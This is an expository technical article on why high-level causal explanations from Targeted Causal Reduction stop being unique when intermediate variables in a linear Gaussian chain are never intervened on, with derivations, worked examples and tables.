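# Non-uniqueness of high-level causal explanations when some intermediate variables are never intervened on

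## What does it mean for a high-level explanation to agree with interventions?

A high-level causal explanation replaces a detailed model of a system with a much smaller one, often just a single cause Z and the outcome Y to be explained. The usual test is to intervene on the detailed system and check whether the small model predicts what happens, but more than one explanation can pass. Suppose that X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3 and X3 influences Y, and that experimenters shift the values of X1 and X2 but never intervene on X3. Then "X2 is the cause of Y" and "X3 is the cause of Y" both pass perfectly, and more experiments of this kind can't distinguish them. The example comes from an appendix to *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024), where it illustrates a limit of the paper's uniqueness theorem.

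Small causal models are attractive because people can read them. A climate simulation or a model of a brain circuit may run on thousands of coupled equations, and even if each equation is simple, there may be no short explanation of why something happened. A simpler description is sometimes possible, as when several masses joined by springs are pushed at various times. Predicting the path of each mass requires solving all the equations together, but the final horizontal speed of their centre of mass responds only to the sum of the horizontal outside forces (with friction, later pushes count for more in the sum), so one aggregate quantity can stand in for the whole system. Researchers who study neural networks hope for something similar, because they know the detailed model completely but cannot make sense of it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) presents a link to a readable causal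 model as a possible gold standard for interpretability.

### Structural causal models and two ways to intervene

The detailed (low-level) model and the small (high-level) one are both structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables, an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The equations have a direction: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and not the other way round. The general definition allows loops, and noise terms that depend on one another. The chain needs neither. Its equations are

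X1 = U1 + i1,  X2 = X1 + U2 + i2,  X3 = X2 + U3,  Y = X3 + U4.

U1 to U4 are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each is noise that enters at its own variable and does not come from that variable's causes. i1 and i2 are the amounts that experimenters add, and they are zero when nobody intervenes. X3 has no such term, so it is an unintervened variable. It is also a mediator, because i1 and i2 affect Y only through X3.

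A scientific simulation that solves a differential equation step by step has the same chain structure as the four lines of algebra. The program computes each state from the previous one and, if the system is random, adds a new random increment. The chain has one variable for each time step, and each increment is noise that directly affects only that step's variable.

Adding i2 to the equation for X2 is a shift intervention. A hard intervention (or do-intervention) instead replaces the equation with a fixed value, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. A hard intervention might set X2 = 5, and the corresponding shift would set X2 = X1 + U2 + 5. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) gives a medical example of a shift, in which a doctor raises each patient's usual dose by a fixed amount instead of giving every patient the same dose. Whatever determined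 the usual dose still influences the new one. Shifts also occur naturally in biology. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) points out that if a substance multiplies the concentration of an RNA molecule in a cell by a constant factor, it shifts the logarithm of the concentration by a constant.

The difference matters most when an experimenter disturbs many variables at once, because hard interventions mask each other. If somebody fixes X2 at 5, then whatever they did to X1 in the same run leaves no trace in Y, since the equation that carried the influence of X1 is gone. In a long chain only the hard intervention nearest the outcome has any effect. An experimenter who fixes each of 100 links with a probability of one in ten will make about ten interventions in a typical run and learn about one of them. Kekić and colleagues give this masking, which gets worse as the number of variables grows,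 as their reason for preferring interventions that leave the usual causes in place. With shifts, nothing disappears. Substituting the equations of the chain into one another gives

Y = i1 + i2 + U1 + U2 + U3 + U4,

so a single run carries the effects of both shifts.

### Exact transformations

Comparing the two models requires two maps between them. The variable map, τ (tau), computes the high-level variables from the low-level ones. It might set Z = X3 or Z = X1 + X2. The intervention map, ω (omega), turns a low-level intervention, such as the pair (i1, i2), into a high-level one, here a single number that the small model adds to Z. Researchers often also require an alignment, which assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable. Z may then depend only on variables in its own group, and only low-level interventions on that group may count as interventions on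 Z. Without a rule like this, Z could be a copy of Y, which would make the explanation trivial.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, used the two maps to define when models at different levels agree. Intervene on the low-level model with i, then compute Z and Y with τ. The result is a probability distribution, P(Y, Z; i). Alternatively, apply the translated intervention ω(i) directly to the high-level model, which gives a distribution Q(Y, Z; ω(i)). The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if

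P(Y, Z; i) = Q(Y, Z; ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

Interventional consistency means that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. The entire distributions must match, so a small model that gets the average of Y right but its spread wrong is not consistent.

The definition puts two further conditions on ω. First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that any intervention on Z can be carried out at the low level. Second, ω must preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another, as fixing both X1 and X2 extends fixing X1 alone, then its translation must extend the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote the order condition for hard interventions. Kekić and colleagues apply the definition to shifts, and their version keeps the first condition but omits the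 second.

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a summary that fails. Diets that raise LDL cholesterol and diets that raise HDL cholesterol both raise the total, but according to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL makes heart disease more likely and HDL makes it less likely. Two interventions can therefore be identical at the high level, raising total cholesterol by the same amount, and have opposite effects on heart disease. No model that contains only the total can match both effects, and dietary trials reached contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol.

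The same failure occurs in the chain when Z = X1 + X2. Shifting X1 by 1 also raises X2 by 1, so Z goes up by 2 and Y by 1. Shifting X2 by 2 also raises Z by 2, but Y goes up by 2. The high-level model would have to predict two different changes in Y from the same intervention on Z.

Whether a summary is exact depends on which interventions are allowed, and that set is part of the model's specification. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if the set were larger. They also prove that, in a model without loops, deleting all the variables that no intervention acts on gives an exact transformation. They acknowledge in the discussion section that their paper gives no criterion for choosing among several exact transformations of the same system.

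*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the same two maps to connect a neural network to a proposed explanation of it. Its intervention map goes in the opposite direction, though, from interventions on the explanation to manipulations inside the network.

### Targeted Causal Reduction and its consistency loss

One can verify an exact transformation once a high-level model has been proposed, but finding one is harder. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* that perfect equality is often unattainable and that many consistent reductions may exist, so a search needs extra constraints. In Targeted Causal Reduction (TCR), which Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve introduced, the main constraint is the target Y, which the user chooses first. Y must be a known function of the low-level variables, such as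 the final speed of a centre of mass or the total reward that a robot collects. The method then learns the cause Z, the intervention map and the mechanism that leads from Z to Y. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call this approach target-centred, in contrast to their own search for a high-level model, which doesn't require choosing an outcome in advance.

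TCR can learn several independent causes at once, but the ambiguity already arises with one. In the linear version Z is a weighted sum of low-level variables, ω is a weighted sum of the shifts, and the mechanism is

Y = αZ + β + R,

where α and β are constants and R is a residual with mean zero. Two restrictions give this equation its causal content. High-level interventions may act on Z but never directly on Y, so the model has to route every change that an intervention makes in Y through Z. And the residual must be independent of Z. Because of this independence, the slope α that an observer would estimate from undisturbed data must also be the number of units by which Y moves when an intervention moves Z by one unit. A variable that goes up and down with Y mainly because something else drives both will generally fail, since the two numbers come apart.

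TCR scores each candidate by its consistency loss. The loss is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), which measures how poorly a distribution Q serves as a substitute for P. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that P assigns to an outcome and the probability that Q assigns to it, and average this over outcomes drawn from P. The divergence is zero if the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same variance s² and means a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2s²). The consistency loss is the expected divergence between the two distributions that an exact transformation would make equal:

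Loss = E[ KL( P(Y, Z; i) ‖ Q(Y, Z; ω(i)) ) ].

Here E stands for the average over interventions i, which the user draws from a distribution of their choice. Kekić and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the transformation is exact for almost all of these interventions. They also show that it is an upper bound on the error for Y alone, measured as a divergence in the same way. A candidate with zero loss therefore predicts the right distribution of the outcome across the experiments performed. (The linear algorithm computes the loss as if all the distributions were normal, from means and covariances that it estimates by simulation.)

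The joint distribution of Y and Z is the distribution of Z times the distribution of Y given Z, and this lets one split the loss in two:

Loss = E[ KL( P(Z; i) ‖ Q(Z; ω(i)) ) + KL( P(Y | Z; i) ‖ Q(Y | Z) ) ],

with the second divergence averaged over the values that Z takes under intervention i. The first term is the cause part. It is zero when Z moves under each intervention as the intervention map predicts. The second is the mechanism part, which compares the behaviour of Y at a given value of Z with the learned mechanism. Note that Q(Y | Z) does not mention the intervention. Since nothing at the high level may act on Y directly, one fixed mechanism has to fit the results of every experiment.

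In the chain, let i1 and i2 be independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider the candidate Z = X1 with ω(i) = i1. Under any intervention X1 has mean i1 and variance 1, as ω predicts, so the cause part is zero. If ω had counted only half of each shift, the predicted mean would be off by i1/2 and the cause part would be i1²/8. The mechanism part is positive because, given X1 = z, the outcome has mean z + i2 and variance 3, and a fixed mechanism cannot depend on i2. With Y = Z + R and a residual variance of 3, the divergence is i2²/6, which averages to about 0.17. Raising the residual variance to 4 to account for the variation from i2 lowers the average loss to ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.14, the minimum over α, β and the residual variance. X1 fails as the single cause because shifts of X2 affect Y without going through X1.

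If nobody ever shifts X2, then i2 is zero in every run, the mismatch vanishes, and Z = X1 gets a perfect score, even though the system has not changed. This happens because the average covers only the interventions performed. Kekić and colleagues state that the solution may depend on which variables the interventions act on. They treat the choice of distribution partly as an advantage, since scientists can give more weight to the interventions that matter in their field. They contrast their average with an earlier proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, which takes the worst case over interventions. That would penalise a rare but large error more heavily, but it would also miss errors that occur only under interventions left out of the set considered.

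### Identifiability, and a harmless kind of non-uniqueness

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. In TCR, the data are samples from the low-level model under the interventions performed, and the quantity is the high-level cause. If two candidate causes both have a loss of exactly zero, the cause is not identifiable, and more samples from the same interventions will not distinguish them.

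Some non-uniqueness is always present but harmless. If we replace Z by 5Z, multiply ω by 5 and divide α by 5, the loss and every prediction about Y stay the same. Adding a constant to Z changes nothing either, because β can absorb it. This is like choosing between centimetres and inches, and the resulting models give the same account of what causes Y. The weights that ω gives to shifts of unintervened variables are also arbitrary, since they only ever multiply zero, and Kekić and colleagues set them to zero.

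The candidates X2 and X3 differ by more than a change of units. X3 equals X2 plus the private noise U3, so two runs with the same value of X2 will almost always have different values of X3. In a simulation, X2 and X3 could be the states of the system at two different times.

Kekić and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normal noise, exactly one single-cause explanation reaches zero loss, up to rescaling. The proof assumes that the variables making up the target do not affect the candidate causes. It also requires sufficiently varied interventions. As many linearly independent shifts as there are intervened variables, plus runs without interventions, are enough. Finally, the interventions must reach every low-level variable that is not part of the target, which for the chain would mean shifting X3 as well.

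## Why does an intermediate variable that is never intervened on allow a second explanation?

If experimenters shift X3 as well as X1 and X2, the chain has exactly one explanation with zero loss, apart from changes of unit. Working through that case first makes it easier to see what goes missing when they leave X3 alone. So suppose for now that the equation for X3 has an intervention term like the others:

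X1 = U1 + i1,  X2 = X1 + U2 + i2,  X3 = X2 + U3 + i3,  Y = X3 + U4.

### One explanation when experimenters shift every candidate cause

The uniqueness theorem that Kekić and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.4 in the published paper) needs four assumptions.

1. The low-level equations are linear, and the noise terms are independent and normal.
2. The alignment divides the low-level variables into a target side, which contains everything in the formula for Y, and a cause side, which supplies the ingredients of Z. Variables on the target side never influence variables on the cause side.
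3. Experimenters shift every variable on the cause side and none on the target side.
4. The shifts vary enough. It suffices that they have a probability density and that every combination of small shifts can occur. A finite list of experiments also works: for n variables on the cause side, n linearly independent shifts plus some undisturbed runs.

In the chain, the cause side is X1, X2 and X3, and the target side is Y alone. Four experiments satisfy the last assumption: one that changes nothing, and three that shift X1, X2 and X3 separately. Experiments that always shift all three variables by equal amounts would not satisfy it, however many there were, because each shift is a multiple of the others.

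Now take an arbitrary candidate, Z = t1X1 + t2X2 + t3X3, with an intervention map that moves Z by w1i1 + w2i2 + w3i3. In the linear case the two maps come down to these weights, τ = (t1, t2, t3) and ω = (w1, w2, w3). Substituting the equations of the chain gives

Z = (t1 + t2 + t3)(U1 + i1) + (t2 + t3)(U2 + i2) + t3(U3 + i3).

The proof first considers runs without shifts, where Z is normal with mean 0 and a variance that depends on the weights. The high-level model must give Z the same distribution. Every candidate can do so because the mean and variance of Z are free parameters of that model, so this step rules none of them out.

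Next, the changes in Z have to match. Shifting X1 by i1 moves Z by (t1 + t2 + t3)i1, so w1 must equal t1 + t2 + t3. Similarly, w2 = t2 + t3 and w3 = t3. This leaves each candidate with only one possible intervention map, but still doesn't eliminate any candidates.

It is the changes in Y that single out one candidate. Y is the sum of the three shifts and the four noise terms, so a shift of one unit at any of the three variables raises Y by one unit on average. The high-level model predicts a change of α times the change in Z. The two agree for all shifts only if

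α(t1 + t2 + t3) = 1,  α(t2 + t3) = 1,  αt3 = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives t1 = 0, and subtracting the third from the second gives t2 = 0. In units where α = 1, the solution is τ = (0, 0, 1) and ω = (1, 1, 1). The cause is X3, and a shift of any of the three variables counts as an equal shift of X3.

Consistency requires the whole distributions of Y to match, not just the averages compared so far. They match when Z = X3, because Y = Z + U4 and U4 is independent of X3 whatever shifts the experimenters apply. Given Z = z, Y therefore has mean z and variance 1 in every experiment, so the loss is zero.

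Z = X2 fails here because a shift of X3 raises Y but leaves X2 unchanged. If the shifts of X3 are normal with mean 0 and variance v, and independent of the other shifts, the smallest loss that Z = X2 can reach is ½ ln(1 + v/2). This is about 0.20 for v = 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it is about 0.0025, and telling X2 from a perfect explanation would take many runs. If X3 is never shifted, v = 0 and the smallest loss is zero.

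### The general proof

For an arbitrary linear system the steps are the same, with matrices in place of the sums. Let A11 contain the direct effects of the cause-side variables on one another, A01 their direct effects on the target side, and A00 the direct effects within the target side. τ0 is the list of weights that compute Y from the target-side variables. Solving the cause-side equations gives

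X = M(U + i), with M = (I − A11)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and X, U and i cover the cause side only. Each entry of M is the total effect that a unit shift of one variable has on another, added up over all the paths between them. (The inverse exists because the system has no loops.) It also helps to define

b = A01ᵀ(I − A00)⁻ᵀτ0.

The superscript T stands for the transpose, and −T for the transpose of the inverse. Each entry of b is the effect of one cause-side variable on Y along paths that don't pass through any other cause-side variable. In the chain, b = (0, 0, 1) because only X3 appears in the equation for Y.

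Matching the changes in Z requires τᵀMi = ωᵀi for every shift i, and matching the changes in Y requires bᵀMi = ατᵀMi. If the shifts cover all directions, the i can be dropped from both equations, which gives ω = Mᵀτ and bᵀM = ατᵀM. M has an inverse, so the second equation reduces to ατ = b, and the weights of Z are b up to a change of units. If the experiments leave out a direction, the equation for Y holds only along the directions tried, so the i can't be dropped.

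With α = 1, the solution is

τ = A01ᵀ(I − A00)⁻ᵀτ0  and  ω = (I − A11)⁻ᵀτ.

(The main text of the published paper prints A00 where the formula for τ should begin with A01. Taken literally, that would give every variable in the chain a weight of zero, because Y has no effect on itself and A00 is therefore zero. The proof in the appendix has the correct formula.)

Because the loss is an average, it could be zero even if the distributions disagree for a few interventions of total probability zero. The undisturbed case, i = 0, is such an intervention when the shifts have a density. Kekić and colleagues use continuity to rule out such a mismatch at i = 0. The divergence between two normal distributions changes continuously with the shift, so a mismatch there would persist for small shifts around it, which have positive probability. The argument also depends on the distribution of Y given Z. Once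 ατ = b, the covariance of Y and Z is α times the variance of Z, so the slope in undisturbed data is also α. The remaining variation in Y comes only from noise on the target side, which no shift changes.

When Y is a single low-level variable, τ contains the coefficients in Y's equation, so only direct causes of Y get any weight, while ω contains the total effect of each shift on Y. The two lists are the same if the cause-side variables don't influence one another, but they are very different in a chain. If each link had a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1, τ would be (0, 0, 0.5), with all the weight still on X3, and ω would be (0.125, 0.25, 0.5), with the weights halving at each step away from Y.

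The linear theorem also needs some shift to affect Y, although this condition is left unstated. Otherwise b is zero, and any variable on the cause side can serve as Z with α = 0. Kekić and colleagues state the condition in their 2025 paper, in a nonlinear version of the theorem that likewise requires shifts of every candidate cause. The theorem covers only a single high-level cause. With several, zero loss does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, if Y is the sum of three independent variables A, B and C plus noise, then A + B and C are a consistent pair of causes, and so are A and B + C. Kekić and colleagues point out that one cause may provide the whole explanation while the others are irrelevant to Y, and they add a term to the objective to discourage this.

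Kekić and colleagues also checked that their learning algorithm finds the solution. They simulated 20 linear systems, drawing the non-zero coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and using standard normal noise and shifts. They compared the learned weights with the formulas using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and so ignores harmless rescaling. The learned weights converged to the theoretical ones. This tests the optimisation more than the theorem, which has a proof. The simulations cover only systems in which the shifts reach every candidate cause, so they don't show which solution the algorithm would find if there were two.

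### Two explanations when nobody shifts X3

Now remove the shifts of X3, so that X3 = X2 + U3 again. The equation αt3 = 1 came from those shifts, and it disappears with them. What remains is

α(t1 + t2 + t3) = 1  and  α(t2 + t3) = 1.

These still force t1 = 0, so X1 gets no weight. But they fix only the sum of t2 and t3, not how it is divided between X2 and X3. In units where α = 1, the mixture Z = (1 − c)X2 + cX3 correctly predicts the average effect of every shift for any value of c.

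The distribution of Y given Z narrows this down. Since X3 is X2 plus U3, the mixture and the outcome are

Z = X2 + cU3  and  Y = Z + (1 − c)U3 + U4.

The high-level model requires the residual, which is everything after Z in the second equation, to be independent of Z. Both contain U3, and their covariance is c(1 − c) times the variance of U3. This covariance is zero only if c = 0 or c = 1, so Z = X2 and Z = X3 are the only mixtures that meet the requirement.

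To check the two solutions, suppose someone shifts X1 by 1 and X2 by 2. Both solutions have the intervention map ω = (1, 1, 0), which predicts that Z rises by 3.

- With Z = X3, the cause has mean 3 and variance 3, because it contains U1, U2 and U3. The outcome is Y = Z + U4, so the model gives Y a mean of 3 and a variance of 3 + 1 = 4.
- With Z = X2, the cause has mean 3 and variance 2, because it contains only U1 and U2. The outcome is Y = Z + U3 + U4, so the model gives Y a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 + 2 = 4.

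In the low-level model Y also has mean 3 and variance 4, since it is the sum of the two shifts and four noise terms. Each high-level model reproduces not only this distribution but also the joint distribution of Y with its own cause. The same holds for any other values of i1 and i2, so both losses are exactly zero. Stronger shifts, more varied shifts or more runs would not change this as long as X3 stays out of the experiments. (The two models do differ in how closely one can predict Y in a single run after seeing Z.)

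Kekić and colleagues prove the general result, Proposition D.2, differently. They assume that experimenters shift only some of the cause-side variables, that the shifted variables affect the target side only through the unshifted ones, and that the unshifted variables do not affect the shifted ones. Under these conditions, at least two different single-cause explanations have zero loss.

The proof obtains both explanations by applying the uniqueness theorem to two different alignments. One alignment keeps the unintervened variables on the cause side. The theorem then gives an explanation that would be correct for shifts of every variable on that side. It is therefore also correct for the smaller set of experiments in which the shifts of the unintervened variables are always zero. In the chain, this explanation is Z = X3. The theorem no longer guarantees that it is the only one, because experimenters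 don't shift every variable on the cause side.

The other explanation comes from moving the unintervened variables to the target side. In the chain, the cause side is now X1 and X2, and the target side is X3 and Y. The user's target has not changed, because X3 gets a weight of zero in the formula for Y. Influence still runs only from the cause side to the target side, and experimenters now shift every variable on the cause side and none on the target side. All the assumptions of the uniqueness theorem hold again. Its formula gives X1 a weight of 0 and X2 a weight of 1, so the explanation is Z = X2. In general, this explanation puts all its weight on intervened variables, while the one from the original alignment puts all its weight on unintervened ones, so they can't be rescaled versions of each other.

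The second explanation is possible only because nobody intervenes on X3. If experimenters did, they would be intervening on the target side of the new alignment, and the theorem would not apply.

The user can only partly settle the matter by fixing the alignment in advance. X2 is also a weighted sum of X1, X2 and X3, with weights (0, 1, 0), so the original alignment allows both explanations. To get a single solution, the user has to remove X3 from the cause side, which rules out Z = X3 without any evidence against it.

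The argument does not require all influence to pass through the unintervened variables; that assumption only makes the statement simpler. Suppose X2 also affects Y directly, so that Y = X2 + X3 + U4. X3 alone is no longer a consistent cause. The original alignment gives Z = X2 + X3, and moving X3 to the target side gives Z = X2 with α = 2. Both have zero loss. Since X2 + X3 equals 2X2 + U3, the two explanations differ only in whether U3 is on the cause side or the target side, as in the simple chain.

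### Counting private noise as cause or as residual

Writing the outcome as cause plus residual shows how the two explanations treat U3, the private noise of X3:

Z = X3:  Y = (i1 + i2 + U1 + U2 + U3) + (U4)

Z = X2:  Y = (i1 + i2 + U1 + U2) + (U3 + U4)

The first bracket is the cause and the second is the residual. In both explanations, the cause contains U1, U2 and the two shifts, and the residual contains U4. The explanations differ only in where U3 goes.

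The experiments determine how much of U1 and U2 belongs in Z, because the noise and the shift at a variable enter its equation as a sum. X1 equals U1 + i1, and nothing further along the chain depends on U1 or i1 separately, so shifting X1 by one unit has the same effect as raising U1 by one unit. Z must therefore contain U1 with the same weight as i1, and the experiments determine that weight. The same holds for X2. No experiment adds a shift to U3, so the experiments don't determine how much of U3 belongs in Z. The only remaining constraint is that Z and the residual must be independent, and they are independent whether U3 goes entirely into Z or entirely into the residual.

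The low-level system is fully specified by four known equations, and anyone who records X2 and X3 can compute U3 in each run as X3 − X2 and confirm that it affects Y. The only question the experiments leave open is how a summary with a single cause should classify this influence, and better measurement of the chain wouldn't answer it.

Setting Z to the average of X2 and X3 splits U3 between the two brackets, but this choice is not consistent. Here Z equals X2 + ½U3. In undisturbed runs its variance is 1 + 1 + ¼ = 9/4 and its covariance with Y is 1 + 1 + ½ = 5/2, so the slope estimated from undisturbed data is (5/2)/(9/4) = 10/9. When experimenters shift X1 or X2 by one unit, Z and Y each rise by one unit, so the slope under intervention is 1, and a single α can't equal both slopes. They differ because half of U3 is in Z and the other half is in the residual, so U3 influences both, like a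 confounder in an observational study, and inflates the undisturbed slope by about 11 percent.

The table compares four mixtures of X2 and X3. The last column gives each mixture's smallest achievable loss when i1 and i2 are independent normal draws with variance 1.

| Candidate Z | Weight of U3 in Z | Slope in undisturbed runs | Slope under shifts of X1 or X2 | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
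| X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½X2 + ½X3 | ½ | 10/9 | 1 | 0.005 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2X3 − X2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.059 |

Note how small the loss of the average is. For comparison, Z = X1 had a loss of about 0.14 under the same interventions. Stronger shifts of X1 and X2 hardly help, because the loss of the average stays below 0.012 however large they are. The loss is also the expected difference in log-likelihood per run between the true distribution and the best high-level model, so a hundred runs would produce a difference of only about 0.5. An experiment of that size couldn't reliably rule out the average, though 10,000 simulated runs could. In theory there are exactly two solutions among these mixtures, but in a small sample anything between X2 and X3 may look about equally good. (With several unintervened variables, the number of exact solutions can be much larger.)

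All of this depends on X3 having its own noise, U3. If U3 were always zero, as in a simulation without random terms, the covariance c(1 − c)Var(U3) would be zero for every c, and every mixture would be consistent. But X2 and X3 would then be equal in every run, so every mixture would give the same value of Z. The choice of mixture would only affect which variable, or which moment in a simulation, the explanation refers to.

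Adding a condition in which experimenters shift X3 by a fixed amount removes the ambiguity. Together with undisturbed runs and separate shifts of X1 and X2, this condition is enough for the finite version of the uniqueness theorem to apply. The equation αt3 = 1 then holds again, so U3 must be part of the cause and Z = X3 is the only remaining explanation. This answer is specific to a low-level model with these variables. If X3 and Y are states of a simulation at successive times, a finer time grid adds states between them. Each added state has private noise, which could again count as part of either the cause or the residual unless experimenters shift that state too.

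Both solutions give i3 a weight of zero in ω, but only by the convention for unintervened variables. For Z = X3, the correct weight would be 1 if someone shifted X3, so the zero shouldn't be read as a prediction that adding something to X3 leaves it unchanged. For Z = X2, the zero is correct because shifting X3 has no effect on X2. However, the shift would still change Y, which a model with X2 as the only cause of Y could not explain.

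## How many equally consistent explanations are there?

Kekić and colleagues prove that at least two explanations have zero loss when nobody shifts the mediators, but their proposition doesn't give the total number. The derivation below, which is new, finds the full set for linear systems with independent normal noise. There are exactly two explanations when one unintervened variable affects Y, as in the chain, but infinitely many when a second unintervened variable is added.

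### The general condition

Each variable Xj on the cause side has its private noise Uj. In a linear system, Y and Z are both weighted sums of these noises and the shifts, and Y also includes noise from the target side. Let yj be the weight of Uj in Y, which is the total effect on Y of raising Uj by one unit, and let zj be the weight of Uj in Z. The zj fully describe a candidate, because they determine the weights of X1, X2 and so on in Z.

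We choose the units of Z so that α = 1. As in the shorter chain, if the shifts vary enough and at least one of them affects Y, shifting Xj determines how much of its noise belongs in Z, so zj = yj. If experimenters never shift Xj, zj is free. The noises of the shifted variables cancel in the residual Y − Z, which leaves the sum of (yj − zj)Uj over the unshifted variables, plus the noise from the target side.

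The residual must be independent of Z, and for normal variables that means zero covariance:

Σ Var(Uj) zj (yj − zj) = 0, summed over the unintervened variables.

This equation is the only remaining requirement. If the weights satisfy it, Z moves under every shift as the intervention map predicts, the residual doesn't move, and the loss is exactly zero.

If only one variable is never intervened on, the equation is z(y − z) = 0, so z is either 0 or y. If there are more, only the sum of the terms has to be zero, so a positive term can offset a negative one.

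If we multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its noise, we can treat the resulting lists, z and y, as arrows from the origin. The equation then means that z is perpendicular to y − z. By Thales' theorem, the solutions for z form a sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to y. This sphere is just the two end points in one dimension, a circle in two, and the surface of a ball in three. Z contains no unintervened noise when z = 0, and all the unintervened noise that reaches Y when z = y.

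### Two unintervened mediators give a circle

Extend the chain by one link, and let experimenters shift X1 and X2 only:

X1 = U1 + i1,  X2 = X1 + U2 + i2,  X3 = X2 + U3,  X4 = X3 + U4,  Y = X4 + U5.

All noises have variance 1, and each affects Y with weight 1. The condition becomes z3(1 − z3) + z4(1 − z4) = 0, which is the same as

(z3 − ½)² + (z4 − ½)² = ½.

This is a circle around (½, ½) that passes through the four corners of the unit square. Translated back into the variables of the chain, each point on it stands for the explanation

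Z = (1 − z3)X2 + (z3 − z4)X3 + z4X4.

The table lists the four corners and one point between two of them.

| z3 | z4 | Z | Unintervened noise in Z | Unintervened noise in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | X2 | none | U3 + U4 |
| 1 | 0 | X3 | U3 | U4 |
| 1 | 1 | X4 | U3 + U4 | none |
| 0 | 1 | X2 + X4 − X3 | U4 | U3 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2X2 + 0.6X3 + 0.6X4 | 1.2U3 + 0.6U4 | −0.2U3 + 0.4U4 |

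At each corner, the noise of every unintervened variable is either entirely in the cause or entirely in the residual. At three corners, the cause is a single variable, and the argument Kekić and colleagues use for their proposition produces all three of these causes. The cause is X4 if X3 and X4 stay on the cause side, X3 if X4 moves to the target side, and X2 if both move.

X4 − X3 is U4, so the explanation at the fourth corner adds the later noise to X2 and leaves out the earlier noise. Its loss is zero, even though the alignment argument can't produce it. That would require moving X3 to the target side while keeping X4 on the cause side, but X3 influences X4, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't allow influence from the target side to the cause side.

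The last row of the table is harder to make sense of. Its weights, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, add up to 1, so shifting X1 or X2 by one unit moves Z by one unit, just as it moves Y. The covariance between Z and the residual is 1.2 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 + 0.24 = 0. Both noises appear in both Z and the residual, and either alone would create a correlation, but the two correlations cancel. The plain average of X3 and X4 has z3 = 1 and z4 = ½, which leaves a covariance of ¼ with nothing to cancel it, so it lies inside the circle and isn't consistent.

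Such cancellations are possible because rotating a pair of independent normal variables with equal variance gives another independent pair. For example, the noises V1 = (2U3 + U4)/√5 and V2 = (U3 − 2U4)/√5 are again independent and normal with variance 1, and U3 + U4 equals (3V1 − V2)/√5. The explanation in the last row puts the V1 part entirely into the cause and the V2 part entirely into the residual, so it is a corner for this rotated pair. Every point on the circle is a corner for some rotated pair of noises.

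This freedom is well known in independent component analysis, a family of methods that try to recover independent sources, such as the voices of several speakers, from recordings that mix them. Rotating a set of independent normal sources with equal variances leaves the distribution of the recordings unchanged (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, use two normal sources to show why the mixing can't be recovered. Two mixtures of the sources are independent exactly when the products of their coefficients, weighted by the variances, add up to zero, which is the condition derived above for Z and the residual.

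Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, find a similar rotation in systems with feedback. If no experiment intervenes on a block of normally distributed sources with rotational symmetry, the covariances determine the sources only up to a rotation, and the causal effects between different variables in the block generally change with that rotation. In their case the detailed model itself is ambiguous, whereas in the chain the detailed model is known and only its summary is ambiguous.

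With k unintervened mediators at the end of a chain, k + 1 single variables each explain Y perfectly, and there are 2^k corners. Ten mediators give 11 single variables and 1,024 corners, all on a nine-dimensional sphere of exact solutions. A simulation that runs for ten more time steps after the last shift would have this structure.

### Variables that have nothing to do with the target

An unintervened variable can add to the ambiguity even if it doesn't affect Y. Go back to the chain with the single mediator X3, and suppose the cause side also includes a variable N that is pure normal noise with variance 1, has no connection to the rest of the system and is never shifted. Its weight in Y is zero, so the condition is

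z3(1 − z3) − zN² = 0.

This is another circle, with a diameter from (0, 0) to (1, 0). It passes through the point (½, ½), where Z = ½X2 + ½X3 + ½N. Without N, the average of X2 and X3 had a small positive loss. Adding half of N, an irrelevant random number, makes the loss exactly zero because the residual now contains ½U3 − ½N, and the covariance from N cancels the covariance from U3.

No one would accept this as a causal explanation of Y, and even occasional interventions on N would rule it out, because Z would change and Y would not. But an algorithm that searches all linear combinations of hundreds of variables could still select it unless its objective penalizes unnecessary variables. If N is the only variable never intervened on, N causes no problem, because the condition reduces to zN² = 0.

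### Non-normal noise leaves only the corners

The cancellation makes Z and the residual uncorrelated, which guarantees independence for normal variables but not for other distributions. Suppose U3 and U4 are two fair coin flips, each equal to +1 or −1. In the explanation −0.2X2 + 0.6X3 + 0.6X4, the coins contribute 1.2U3 + 0.6U4 to the cause and −0.2U3 + 0.4U4 to the residual.

- If both are +1, the contributions are 1.8 and 0.2.
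- If U3 is +1 and U4 is −1, they are 0.6 and −0.6.
- The other two outcomes reverse the signs.

The covariance is still zero, but the first contribution determines the second. The normal noise in the rest of the system weakens this dependence without removing it. The distribution of Y given Z therefore no longer has the form the high-level model requires, and the loss is positive.

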